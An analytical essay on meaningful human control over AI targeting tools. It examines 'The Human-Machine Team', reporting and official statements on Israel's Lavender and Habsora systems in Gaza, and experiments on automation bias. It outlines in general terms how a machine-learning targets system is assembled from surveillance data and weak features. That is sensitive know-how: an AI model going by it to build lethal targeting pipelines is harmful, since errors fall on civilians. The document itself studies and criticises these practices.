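# Meaningful human control after "The Human-Machine Team" and the Lavender reports

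## The book, the Lavender reports and the idea of meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is the demand that people make, understand and answer for decisions to use force, and do more than formally approve them. The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate about "killer robots" in 2013. It was concerned with autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Since 2024, much of the argument has been about more ordinary decision-support systems, software that informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes. A person is always present when these decisions are made, and the dispute is over whether that presence amounts to meaningful control.

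The best-known case comes from Israel, where Brigadier General Y.S. (2021) argued in *The Human-Machine Team* that people and AI working together could produce military targets far faster than people alone. The Guardian used the e-book's digital trail to identify the author as Yossi Sariel, then commander of Unit 8200, Israel's surveillance agency (Davies and McKernan, 2024). Sariel announced his resignation in September 2024, conceding that the unit's warnings before 7 October 2023 had failed to shake the army's assumptions (Israel Hayom, 2024).

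On 3 April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that an Israeli army tool called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The two outlets shared their material with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024). Officers said they had approved some of these people for attack after about 20 seconds of review. The army rejects this account and, in a statement quoted by The Conversation, calls Lavender "simply a database". A second tool, Habsora (the Gospel), suggests buildings and other objects as targets.

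A person or object that such a tool puts forward, before any human decision, is a nomination. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to overlook evidence against it; algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Whoever approves a nomination also has legal duties:

- **Distinction:** attack only fighters and military objectives, never civilians as such.
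- **Proportionality:** do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive against the military advantage anticipated.
- **Precaution:** take all feasible steps to verify the target and to reduce civilian harm.

### The human bottleneck

Much of the book is about cloud storage, classified networks and how to change a large organisation. Brigadier General Y.S wrote it for commanders and senior managers during a year at the US National Defense University in Washington. It does not mention Lavender or Habsora, and a resemblance between its proposals and those tools does not show that the army based them on the book.

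The argument about targets is in chapter 3, and its main example is Lebanon. The author writes that Hezbollah has more than 100,000 rockets, with launchers hidden in towns, villages and homes. It fired over 4,000 in the 33 days of the 2006 war, and he expected thousands a day in the next war. The launchers are hard to find, and hard to hit without killing the people who live around them.

His answer is "targets in context", which come with current information about whether fighters are manning the launcher and whether the army can strike it without harming civilians. He asks the reader to imagine 80,000 such targets before a war and 1,500 new ones every day during it. The number matters to him because, in his theory of victory, an enemy whose position worsens every day will want to stop, so the supply of new targets has to keep up with the fighting.

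Brigadier General Y.S argues that people cannot keep up. Thousands of investigators would need years to produce 80,000 targets, and within weeks or months nobody would know which were still relevant. Adding staff once the war starts does not help enough. Y.S places the human bottleneck at two points because people are too slow both at locating targets and at deciding to approve them.

The second point is the one that bears on human control. If only finding targets were slow, an army could automate that step and leave approval as it was. Once approval also counts as a bottleneck, the human check becomes one of the things to speed up. Speed can help spare civilians, which is one of the book's aims, because a careful review that takes a week may end in a strike on a house after the launcher has gone and a family has returned. This is a reason to check quickly whether the facts still hold, but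 it does not show that the first judgement, that something is a military target at all, can be quick.

### How the targets machine works

A targets machine, in the book's usage, is a machine-learning system that proposes new military targets from many kinds of data. Brigadier General Y.S goes through its construction in order:

1. Gather data, as much and as varied as possible: the battlefield, the population, images, mobile-phone records, phone contacts, social-media connections.
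2. Store and link the data so that a machine can process it.
3. Choose a model. The best, he thinks, combines a few strong features from classified sources with hundreds or thousands of weak ones. His examples of weak features are sharing a WhatsApp group with a Hezbollah member, getting a new phone every few months and changing address often. Targets already known for certain serve as a control group.
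4. Train the model, and correct it where it leans too heavily on one kind of evidence, such as patterns in pictures.
5. Evaluate it on data it has not seen, then tune it, for instance by giving more weight to a feature that turned out to be strong.
6. Let it predict, which here means suggesting places where launchers may be hidden.

The remark that critics have most reason to examine comes at the fifth step, where the author writes that results never match the model completely and that a match of 70% or 80% is usually "good enough".

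He does not define the match, so the percentage alone gives almost no indication of how many wrong nominations a reviewer would see. If it means the share of nominations that are correct, then 20% to 30% are wrong, which is 16,000 to 24,000 of the 80,000 pre-war targets and 300 to 450 of each day's 1,500. If it means the share of test cases the model sorts correctly, the share of wrong nominations also depends on how rare real targets are. Suppose a hypothetical territory has a million buildings, of which 10,000 hide something military, and a model is right 80% of the time about both kinds. It would flag 8,000 of the military buildings and 198,000 of the civilian ones, so fewer than 4 nominations in 100 would be correct. A competent team would raise the threshold for flagging a building long before using such a list.

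What happens there depends on the catch rate, the share of a tool's wrong nominations that human reviewers reject. The number of wrong targets that get through is

nominations × share wrong × (1 − catch rate).

If a system nominates 1,500 targets a day, a quarter of them are wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors, about 190 wrong targets a day survive review. "The Human-Machine Team" gives figures for the number of nominations and, on one reading, the error rate, but not for the share of errors that reviewers catch.

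Chapter 8 gives reason to be less optimistic about the third term. Analysts have traditionally trusted information more when a separate piece of information supports it, and Brigadier General Y.S expects machines to take over more than half of this cross-checking within a few years. He also recommends creating new units to produce targets from big data. If software both nominates a target and gathers the corroboration, the reviewer may see two supporting items that come from the same mistake, such as a phone number attributed to the wrong man.

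Another difficulty is that the weak features describe people, while the worked example is about places. In chapter 7 the author distinguishes targeting an enemy, which starts with a location and then identifies who is there, from preventing a terrorist attack, which starts with a person and then tries to find him. Lavender, as officers described it, starts with a person and ends in a strike. An analyst who doubts a suspected launcher site can sometimes look at it, but no comparable check settles whether a man who frequently changes phones belongs to an armed group.

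### Partners who object

The book responds to such worries by saying that the machine does not decide. Chapter 1 calls machine learning an assistant. Even where software could lay out options for war or peace, people would choose among them. In the book's account, machines are better than people at generating information from large amounts of data, while people contribute context, feelings and ethics.

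The wording has changed by chapter 3, where the team makes many decisions together and "helps monitor ethical issues", so its results are "mutual decisions" rather than the machine's. Brigadier General Y.S does not explain how the team monitors these issues. The argument therefore depends on the model of teamwork in chapter 2.

That model is havruta, the Jewish practice of studying texts with a partner, named after an Aramaic word for companionship. In a Talmudic story the author retells, Rabbi Yohanan studied for years with Reish Lakish, a former gang leader. Reish Lakish answered every new idea with 24 reasons why it was wrong, and the two then had to work out a better one. After he died, the cleverest student in the academy took his place and gave 24 reasons why Yohanan was right. Yohanan despaired, because agreement produced no new knowledge.

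The story suits the author's purpose well, but he never says which partner is the human. In a targets machine, the software proposes the targets, so the person has to raise the objections. A reviewer who approves whatever the software proposes is acting like the clever student, and automation bias is the tendency that leads reviewers to do this.

Playing Reish Lakish at the speed the book wants would take many reviewers. One person working around the clock on 1,500 nominations a day would have just under 58 seconds for each, or 2.4 seconds for each of 24 objections. Giving every nomination an hour would take about 190 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. The author says intelligence services employ thousands of linguists and image analysts, and he expects machines to take over more than 80% of their tasks within five years. His plan would free enough people for a serious review, but he does not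 propose using them for it.

The tempo alone therefore does not rule out real objection, but an objector needs more than time. Reish Lakish could argue with Yohanan from texts they both knew. A reviewer facing a score built from a thousand weak features cannot retrace the reasoning and needs another source of information, such as a recent image, an informant or knowledge of the neighbourhood. The reviewer also needs permission to take time and to say no, and an organisation that counts approvals as output shows reviewers that it prefers them to approve.

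The book contains one procedure in which people clearly check the machine's output. Brigadier General Y.S describes four steps for finding lone attackers with no organisation behind them. First, people set the limits and supply examples of past attackers. People and machines then work out the characteristics of likely attackers together. The machine names suspects, and people examine them and decide how to act. He credits the method with preventing tens of attacks a month in Israel but gives no breakdown of the figure. His list of steps for the targets machine ends at prediction and includes no such human review. The machine only "suggests" targets, so somebody presumably receives the suggestions, but he does not say what that person must do with them.

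He was aware of the gap. He closes chapter 4 with the question "Are we going to take human lives based on AI?" and asks whether an army should attack a place with people in it because machine learning chose the time and target. He does not answer these questions in the five remaining chapters. He comes closest in a short passage in chapter 6 on American plans for laws and ethics, where the worries are that AI could undermine freedom and that China and Russia might sign rules and then ignore them.

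The theory also seems inconsistent. Chapter 1 says machines are incapable of mutual learning, but chapter 2 bases the human-machine team on it. The denial may cover only machines learning with other machines, since the passage goes on to say that they cannot think as a group. Even so, a machine that grasps neither context nor ethics can contribute to only part of the argument about whether to attack.

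### Two conditions for control

The most influential philosophical account of what control requires beyond a person's presence is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. It sets two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The second, tracing, requires that an outcome can be traced back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible. "System" here includes the operators and the institution as well as the software. Having a person press the button is therefore not enough for control, and in principle it is not always necessary.

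Tracking requires the system's output to change when the relevant reasons change, and these include attacking only military targets and sparing civilians. The book's design does well in one respect, because it is supposed to register that a launcher is unmanned or that civilians are nearby. The weak features do worse, because families who flee fighting change address often, and a cousin or a shopkeeper may share a WhatsApp group with a militant. When such a person is a civilian, the reason not to attack is decisive, yet the score may hardly change. The author also concedes that enemies will try to confuse the machine and that each war differs from the last, so patterns learned beforehand may fail just when the army relies on them. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, and warned that they put the duty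 of distinction at risk.

The six steps do not include proportionality. Someone has to weigh the expected deaths against the value of the target, and the book's division of labour assigns that task to humans. The team as a whole can therefore pass the tracking test only if the reviewer can change the result, because if the reviewer merely confirms it, the system tracks whatever the features track.

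Tracing looks worse at first because the work is divided. Analysts build part of the model and a machine may build the rest, engineers tune it, an officer approves the nomination, and another unit fires. Calling the result a mutual decision spreads responsibility across all of them and a machine that cannot be held responsible. The approving officer may not know what the score means, and the engineers may never learn whom the army struck.

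The tracing condition requires only one suitable person, however. The author's method depends on people who decide that a 70% match is good enough and set how long a review lasts and how many civilian deaths are acceptable, though his phrase obscures them. A commander who makes those choices knowing the likely error rate satisfies the condition far better than an officer at the end of the process.

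### Speed, or the people who set it

Critics of the Gaza campaign disagree on roughly this point. In *Gaza war*, Elke Schwarz describes Lavender as a recommendation system but still concludes that autonomous warfare has already arrived. Her complaint is about speed and scale. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes a line she wrote with Neil Renic: "target expansion, not refinement, is the point and outcome of such systems."

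This description of the book is half right. Brigadier General Y.S. also repeatedly calls for refinement, but he means refinement of each strike, which does not limit total civilian deaths. If better information halves the civilian deaths per strike while the number of strikes rises tenfold, five times as many civilians die. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary published by the London defence institute RUSI, judged that the evidence pointed to AI being used more for speed than for accuracy. According to Utrecht University's summary of their argument, Lauren Gould, Marijn Hoijtink and Linde Arentze stress the limits of relying on a human in the loop as a failsafe.

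Another objection would apply even if human review caught every error. Agenjo, also cited by Opinio Juris, speaks of the "oblivion of human dignity" when data processing determines who counts as an enemy. Mona Shtaya of the Tahrir Institute for Middle East Policy raises a related objection to systems that turn Palestinians into numbers. One can answer that armies kept card indexes of suspects long before machine learning, and that a card is no more personal than a score. That answer has some force against objections to using data at all, but less against objections to a process in which nobody considers the individual at any stage.

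Shtaya was quoted in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, which puts more emphasis on human decisions. The essay states that Israel is not relying on fully autonomous weapons in Gaza. According to its military sources, officials loosened the criteria for killing people in their homes and raised the number of civilian deaths they would accept per strike. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch says that the technology is a problem, but that how the army uses it comes down to "human decisions". The journalist Brian Merchant goes further, arguing that the trouble is what AI lets militaries do, including things they already wanted a pretext for. The essay's experts do not all agree, and the lawyer Alonso Gurmendi Dunkelberg was struck by how much autonomy the army had given the technology.

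The disagreement is about what would have happened if the army had kept Lavender but held to stricter limits on civilian deaths and required a full file on every person. If Campbell and Merchant are right, this would have prevented most of the harm, because the harm came from the policy. Schwarz's argument implies that the stricter rules would not have lasted, because anyone who insists on reading files comes under pressure when the list has tens of thousands of names. Events in Gaza cannot settle this, because the long lists and the loose rules were in force together, and each multiplied the effect of the other.

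The essay is more convincing on the tracing condition, since it identifies commanders who chose the rules and can answer for them. Schwarz is more convincing about the reviewer. A general who deliberately allows 20 seconds is responsible for that choice, but the officer still has only 20 seconds for the review.

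## Testimony and official statements on how Lavender's output was checked

Most public knowledge of how people checked Lavender's output comes from anonymous Israeli officers and from the army's replies to them. Abraham (2024) published the first accounts in *‘Lavender’*, a report carried by +972 Magazine and Local Call. These accounts came from six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI tools for finding people to attack.

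*‘The machine did it coldly’* (McKernan and Davies, 2024) covered the story in the Guardian on the same day as the +972 report. The Guardian said that the six officers had given their testimony to Abraham, so both reports rest on one set of interviews and their agreement adds very little. Some readers still took the Guardian article for a second investigation, and UPI (2024) wrote that the Guardian had "confirmed" the +972 report.

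### What the officers described

Before October 2023, the officers said, the army used the term "human target" only for senior commanders, whom it could kill at home even with civilians nearby. For each one, an officer had to cross-check the evidence of his rank, find his address and establish when he was there. After the Hamas attack of 7 October, the army extended the term to every member of Hamas's military wing. Staff who had handled a few dozen names by hand now needed to process tens of thousands. Most were junior men, whom Israel had not routinely tracked, according to a senior officer called B.

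Lavender supplied the names by using surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to score almost all of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. The software had learned from the records of known members and looked for people who resembled them. Someone then had to set the threshold score at which a person became a potential target. Four of the officers put the list at about 37,000 people. B. said this was the peak and that the number changed with the threshold, which the army lowered on days when it ran short of targets.

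At first, officers used the lists only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, the sources said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender had correctly identified a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then let officers adopt the lists wholesale, without having to look at the raw intelligence or ask why a man had received his score.

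Officers still had to check that the target was male, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. They could do this by listening to a voice. The 20-second figure comes from B., who said he spent about that long on each target "at this stage", did dozens a day, and felt he had "zero added value as a human". Other sources described the same check, but the timing is B.'s estimate of his own work, and he did not present it as a rule.

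B. added that a strike still depended on an examination of the expected harm to civilians. Sources said the army set a limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. B. remembered the limit being 15 in the first week, then falling to five, then rising again. Tracking software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a man came home. One source said he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had dropped.

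Some of the people who described this minimal check also defended it. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and another source thought a junior militant was not worth an officer's time. Their defense of the check makes the testimony harder to dismiss as coming from disaffected opponents, though it does not make the numbers more exact.

### What the army described

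The army's written procedure is much longer. The IDF (2024), as the Israel Defense Forces call themselves, set it out in a statement of 18 June 2024 that they last updated on 19 October 2026:

1. A trained and authorised analyst identifies the target. Software may suggest where to look, but the analyst has to assess the intelligence and apply the legal definition of a target.
2. An authorised intelligence officer approves the identification.
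3. An operational commander decides whether to strike, after hearing from other specialists. The intelligence officers who identify a target do not make this decision.
4. The army takes feasible precautions and assesses proportionality for each specific strike, never for a whole category of targets.

In an earlier, shorter reply to the Guardian in April 2024, the IDF also said that an analyst conducts an independent examination and that each strike is assessed individually. In both texts the IDF calls Lavender a database and denies that it is a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers may attack.

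The denials differ, however. In April the army said that it used no AI to identify militants or to predict "whether a person is a terrorist". In the updated statement, the army drops that denial. It instead denies that its tools select targets autonomously and says that no tool may be the sole basis for identifying a target. A score from 1 to 100 plainly conflicts with the April denial but is easier to reconcile with the later wording, since an analyst could consult a score and still make the identification. The army has not marked which passages it revised, so it is unclear whether it meant to retreat from the April denial or was only editing the text.

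The updated statement is also stricter about Habsora than about Lavender. An analyst who receives a suggestion from Habsora must examine its basis and validity. The army says that Lavender's use "complements existing processes" and that a person's inclusion in the database is not enough. It is unclear how much more an analyst needs, and neither text gives a minimum number of sources, a minimum time or an error rate.

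### Where the accounts really conflict

Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher writing for Opinio Juris in April 2024, thought the army's and the officers' accounts could mostly be reconciled. In his reading, the army was describing what the tools are for and how targeting is supposed to work, and the officers what happened in the first weeks of the war. He noted that the army had not explicitly denied the reported 20-second checks, and it does not deny them in its updated statement either.

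His reading fits cases where soldiers ignored the rules. It fits the accounts of Abraham's sources less well, because they said the army itself had authorised officers to adopt the lists. When an organisation suspends a check, it changes its procedure even if the manual still requires the check, and responsibility lies mainly with the commander who suspended it.

The six officers' testimony and the April denial directly contradict each other on whether the software predicts who is a militant. Abraham also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Col. Yoav", who commanded Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. The colonel described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He insisted that people make the decisions. His lecture is hard to reconcile with the April denial, but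 it is not evidence of how carefully anyone reviewed the results.

Noah Sylvia, who wrote the RUSI commentary, pointed out that Lavender can be called a database and still be a decision-support system, even if it only shows correlations. Analysts who use such a tool need to know how it combines the data and how often it is wrong.

The accounts also conflict over proportionality. A., who served in a target operations room, said officers could kill a junior militant along with up to 20 civilians and that "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist". The army says it never makes such assessments by category. A fixed limit could coexist with individual assessment if commanders treated it as a ceiling and weighed each case below it. Sylvia notes that American forces used a similar cut-off value in Iraq and Afghanistan. But the officers said that nobody weighed individual cases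 for junior targets.

The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* fairly argues that calculating civilian harm is not evidence of an intention to cause it, and notes that Abraham's own sources described such calculations. The important questions are whether the army estimated the harm well and whether the estimate could stop a strike. B.'s complaint that a limit of five made attacks "really difficult" suggests that it sometimes could.

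Elliott found diligent review implausible at the pace of targeting, but his figures support this less than they seem to. The air force announced 3,600 targets in roughly the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and he guessed that about ten military lawyers were on duty at a time. That would still allow almost 17 minutes of a lawyer's time for each target, 50 times as long as B.'s check. Those 100 hours also came before the army approved the lists wholesale, according to the officers.

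Brian Cox, a former US military lawyer, objected in the comments that the law does not require a lawyer to review every file, and that Elliott was basing an accusation of mass crimes on unnamed sources whose reliability he could not test. Elliott replied that the army's own statements matched many of the reported facts. They did match the reports that the tools existed and that the campaign was hasty, but Elliott had only the testimony for the claim that reviewers checked only whether a target was male.

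### Doubts inside Israeli intelligence

The best later evidence on that check comes from a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald. Its reporters did their own interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and obtained documents. Most of their sources were anonymous, so some may also have spoken to Abraham.

Three people told the Post that Lavender gave each person a score. Two said that before the war, soldiers needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to validate a Lavender prediction, and that the army cut this to one when the war began. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was a man. The same person thought it acceptable to halve the checking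 in wartime but said, "The problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work."

According to the Post, vetting a recommendation from Lavender or Habsora took between three minutes and five hours. This does not necessarily contradict B.'s figure of 20 seconds, which covered one stage of review for one class of target, but it is evidence against treating 20 seconds as the army's normal practice. Review probably varied with the unit, the week and the target's rank, and was sometimes almost absent for junior men.

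The Post also reported doubts from before the war. An internal audit found that some Arabic-language software misunderstood slang, and some officers worried that colleagues gave predictions too much weight. Analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, but senior commanders received reports that did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from a human source's. A former senior official doubted that even the person preparing the report always knew the difference.

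In the army's four-step process, a second officer's approval and a commander's decision add safety only if the officer and commander can see something the analyst missed. If the report doesn't show where a claim came from, all three people may approve it based on one score.

The check on civilian harm also had problems. A soldier told the Post that his unit estimated the share of residents remaining in a district by dividing the number of phones connected to a nearby tower by the number of people who normally lived there. If the result was 25% or less, the software showed a green light and a commander could consider bombing the building. The method missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had died. Even an accurate count could mislead, because a district that is three-quarters empty may still contain a house full of people. Sylvia saw no reason to doubt the army's estimates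 of civilian harm, but he wrote before this account appeared.

The army replied to the Post that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage" and made the human-led process more accurate. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, had defended the army's process earlier in 2024, saying that lawyers and commanders sometimes rejected targets the software proposed. By December he was saying that AI had greatly improved the pace but not the quality.

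### How much time a review would take

The table is an illustration, since nobody has shown that the army reviewed all 37,000 names, and 1,500 a day is the wartime figure that Brigadier General Y.S. imagined in his book. Three minutes and five hours are the shortest and longest times in the Post's range.

| Time per target | 37,000 names | 1,500 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 8 hours |
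| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | 75 hours |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 750 hours |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 7,500 hours |

According to the Post, about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock early in the war. If 100 of them had reviewed names for eight hours a day, they could have spent half an hour on each person on the list and finished in just over three weeks. At 20 seconds each, they would have finished in about two hours. Five hours per person was not feasible, but half an hour would have been if the list had stayed the same. The list kept changing because people moved and the army kept adjusting the threshold.

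At 20 seconds each, even 90 checks a day would have taken B. only half an hour, so the length of the list does not explain why each check was so short. The officers attributed the short checks to the sample result, the low value they placed on junior targets and the pressure for more strikes. B. remembered his superiors shouting "Bring us more targets".

There is a hint of the same pressure at the top. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites a Yedioth Ahronoth newspaper account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. The need for approval evidently still limited strikes at that point, and Netanyahu was impatient with it.

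If the 10% error rate held across all 37,000 names, 3,700 would be wrong. That is not a count of wrongful deaths, because the army did not strike everyone on the list. The estimate is also uncertain because it comes from a sample. If the sample contained 300 names, chance alone would leave a range of roughly 2,500 to 5,000 wrong names.

Other problems probably raise the number. A lower threshold admits weaker matches, and B. said that when the army defined membership more broadly, the machine began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. One source who had worked with the data science team said the machine's training data also included civil defence workers. The sample tested "affiliation with Hamas", which was also Gaza's government, so a civilian clerk in one of its ministries might count as a correct match.

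Checking only that a target is male cannot catch any of the men Lavender marked by mistake. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant gave his phone to his son, an older brother or another man. An officer listening only for a male voice would hear one and approve the strike.

### The argument in 2026

The dispute revived in September 2026, when Abraham and Szor presented their documentary *'NAZA'* (2026), named after the army's Hebrew shorthand for collateral damage. According to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026), the film draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel as well as earlier reporting. Twenty-four witnesses are better than the six in the 2024 investigation, but Abraham is again the journalist and the Guardian produced the film, so it extends that investigation more than it tests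 it.

The IDF first challenged the witnesses' identity, saying on 11 September that nobody could verify whether they had served at all, or in what role. By 1 October it was describing them as junior intelligence personnel, according to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026). A week earlier, a military official had told i24NEWS that targeting has seven stages and that every interviewee had served in the first, with no access to the rest. The official may have inferred their stage from what they said on screen; otherwise it is hard to see how the IDF could know it without knowing whether they had served.

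The seven stages are a serious objection to any claim the witnesses make about commanders' decisions, but they matter less to claims about how Lavender's output was checked. If the first stage is identifying targets, as the army's written procedure suggests, the people who worked at that stage are the ones who would know what the analyst's examination consisted of.

*Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the army also denied letting AI select targets or ignoring the results of strikes. Earlier, Sylvia had found no indication that the army was learning from its strikes, and Abraham's sources said it had dropped damage assessments for junior militants. Without such assessments, the army would not have known whether the 90% figure still held after October 2023.

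### What only the records could show

Sylvia wrote in 2024 that outsiders could not fully judge the reported claims without access to the army's systems, and later testimony and denials have not changed that. Access logs would show how long an analyst kept each file open and whether he looked at the intelligence behind the score. Records of the threshold and who changed it would show whether the cursory check was a policy or a lapse. The original sample would show what the checkers counted as a correct match.

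The number of rejections would be especially useful. If one name in ten was wrong and analysts examined each name independently, they should have rejected about one in ten. A rate near zero would support B.'s account, unless an earlier filter had already removed the errors. Mimran said that lawyers and commanders sometimes sent targets back but gave no figure, and the army's statements do not include one either.

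Even complete logs would record only what the reviewers did. Finding out whether the men they approved as targets were militants would require a separate inquiry into the people killed, using witnesses and records from Gaza as well as the army's own files.

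## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's errors

In an experiment, unlike in a war, researchers know the right answer, so they can make some of a machine's advice wrong on purpose and count how often people follow it. The experiment that comes closest to testing soldiers is *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. To match the cadets, the researchers kept only members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

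### Cadets and the public

Each participant decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, based on its wing taper, wing tips and tail. They had 10 or 7 seconds, depending on the round. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

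In the easier rounds, participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Across all trials in these rounds, including those where the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. The researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The range for cadets is wide, 4.4% to 12.1%, because they made only 20 such switches.

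These results do not directly measure how often participants caught the AI's errors. If a participant's first answer was wrong and the AI agreed with it, the participant had no reason to switch, and the error remained. The paper describes an analysis of advice that contradicted the first answer, but its trial counts suggest that it also included advice that agreed. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, with AI advice in about 44% of them, which makes roughly 519 trials with advice of either kind. The paper reports 516 trials for this analysis.

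The same problem affects the results on algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. Only about half the trials contained correct advice, so these figures would mean that both groups rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. More likely, many participants already had the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

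The researchers think West Point's training may explain the cadets' advantage, but they cannot show it. The cadets also scored higher in practice, 77% against the public's 52%, and took the survey in 2025, three years after the public. Neither practice scores nor knowledge of AI predicted who would follow wrong advice once the analysis accounted for each person's group.

### Advice from a robot that was guessing

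Holbrook, Holman and colleagues found far more deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 students in a laboratory and 423 people online. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to recall which symbol it had. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

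The robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, the students reversed their identification 58.3% of the time and the online participants 67.3%. Accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% among the students and from 65.0% to 41.3% online, which is below chance. The robot had told them beforehand that it could be wrong. Its appearance made little difference, since even a plain machine that answered in a text box changed people's minds 65.1% of the time.

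The two studies' rates differ partly because they count different cases. Holbrook and colleagues' reversal rates cover only cases where the robot disagreed, while the West Point rates seem to cover all wrong advice. The larger reason is probably that participants in the drone task had no way to check the robot's advice. Students who kept their answer had rated their confidence at 66% on average before the robot responded, against 49% for those who changed it. Taking a second opinion is reasonable when one is close to guessing, but the students who changed their answer wrongly assumed that the robot's was more reliable.

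A Lavender reviewer who saw only a name and a score would have been in much the same position. Twenty seconds may be enough to compare a wing with a picture, but it is very little time to find out whether a man's phone used to belong to someone else.

Holbrook and colleagues also found that people were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies. They suggest that an unreliable AI may be less likely to persuade people to cause harm than to avoid it. But their participants, like the cadets, formed a view before receiving the advice. Someone reviewing a nomination starts with the machine's classification of the person as a militant, so both experiments may understate deference in target review. Holbrook and colleagues propose making people deliberate before they see the AI's recommendation, though they did not test this.

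Research on cancer screening offers some evidence on what happens when people start from a machine's output. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that participants raised more false alarms with a wrong computer cue than with no cue. Presenting the cues differently cut missed cancers from 32% to 21% but made no clear difference to those false alarms.

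### Knowledge, experience and stated reliability

The West Point study's data on the public came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults. That survey, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), examined how knowledge of AI changes reliance on it. People with the least background in AI changed their answer after its advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with more background and dropped to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate what they know.

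That curve includes every change of answer, even from wrong to right, so it shows who is easiest to persuade, not who catches errors. Few respondents were near the top of the scale, so the drop to 16% is based on fewer people than the rest of the curve.

What people are told about a tool's reliability also affects whether they follow its advice. Some participants read that their adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training", and others that it was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for the well-tested adviser, which Kahn and colleagues take as a sign of sound judgement. It might be outside the experiment, but here the advice was equally likely to be right under either description, so the cadets were responding to a label. A report that Lavender was right 90% of the time could have influenced officers in the same way, even after the figure was no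 longer true.

Telling people how often a machine errs does not necessarily help them catch its errors either. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 70 adults looked for mines in sonar images with an aid that was right 83% of the time. One group was told how often the aid would raise false alarms. That group trusted the aid more and answered more consistently when the rate changed, but was no better at finding mines. After some practice, participants averaged 84% without the aid, compared with 81% and 82% with it. The person and the machine together did no better than either alone, which gives little support to the hope that a human-machine team will correct its own mistakes.

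Experience with a task seems to offer some protection against automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks that fitted their own work. The review suggests that many paid online participants may have had no reason to check the machine's output, which would fit the West Point result and might explain some of the deference in Holbrook and colleagues' online sample.

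Cadets could be swayed on a moral question despite their military training. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then chose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imagined war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 48.8% of those with a robot and 47.6% of those with a human changed their choice. Of the 30 who changed, 28 changed again when the adviser recommended protecting civilians. Neither answer was objectively correct, so these changes were not automation bias, but they are relevant to proportionality, where an officer has to weigh lives and the software may supply the numbers.

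None of these experiments isolates time pressure. The aircraft studies shortened the time and hid more of the aircraft in the same rounds, and people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in those rounds.

### When people reject the machine

People do not always defer. Across the nine countries, participants kept their first answer about three-quarters of the time after hearing from an AI or a human adviser. In the drone task, participants kept at least a third of their answers when the robot disagreed.

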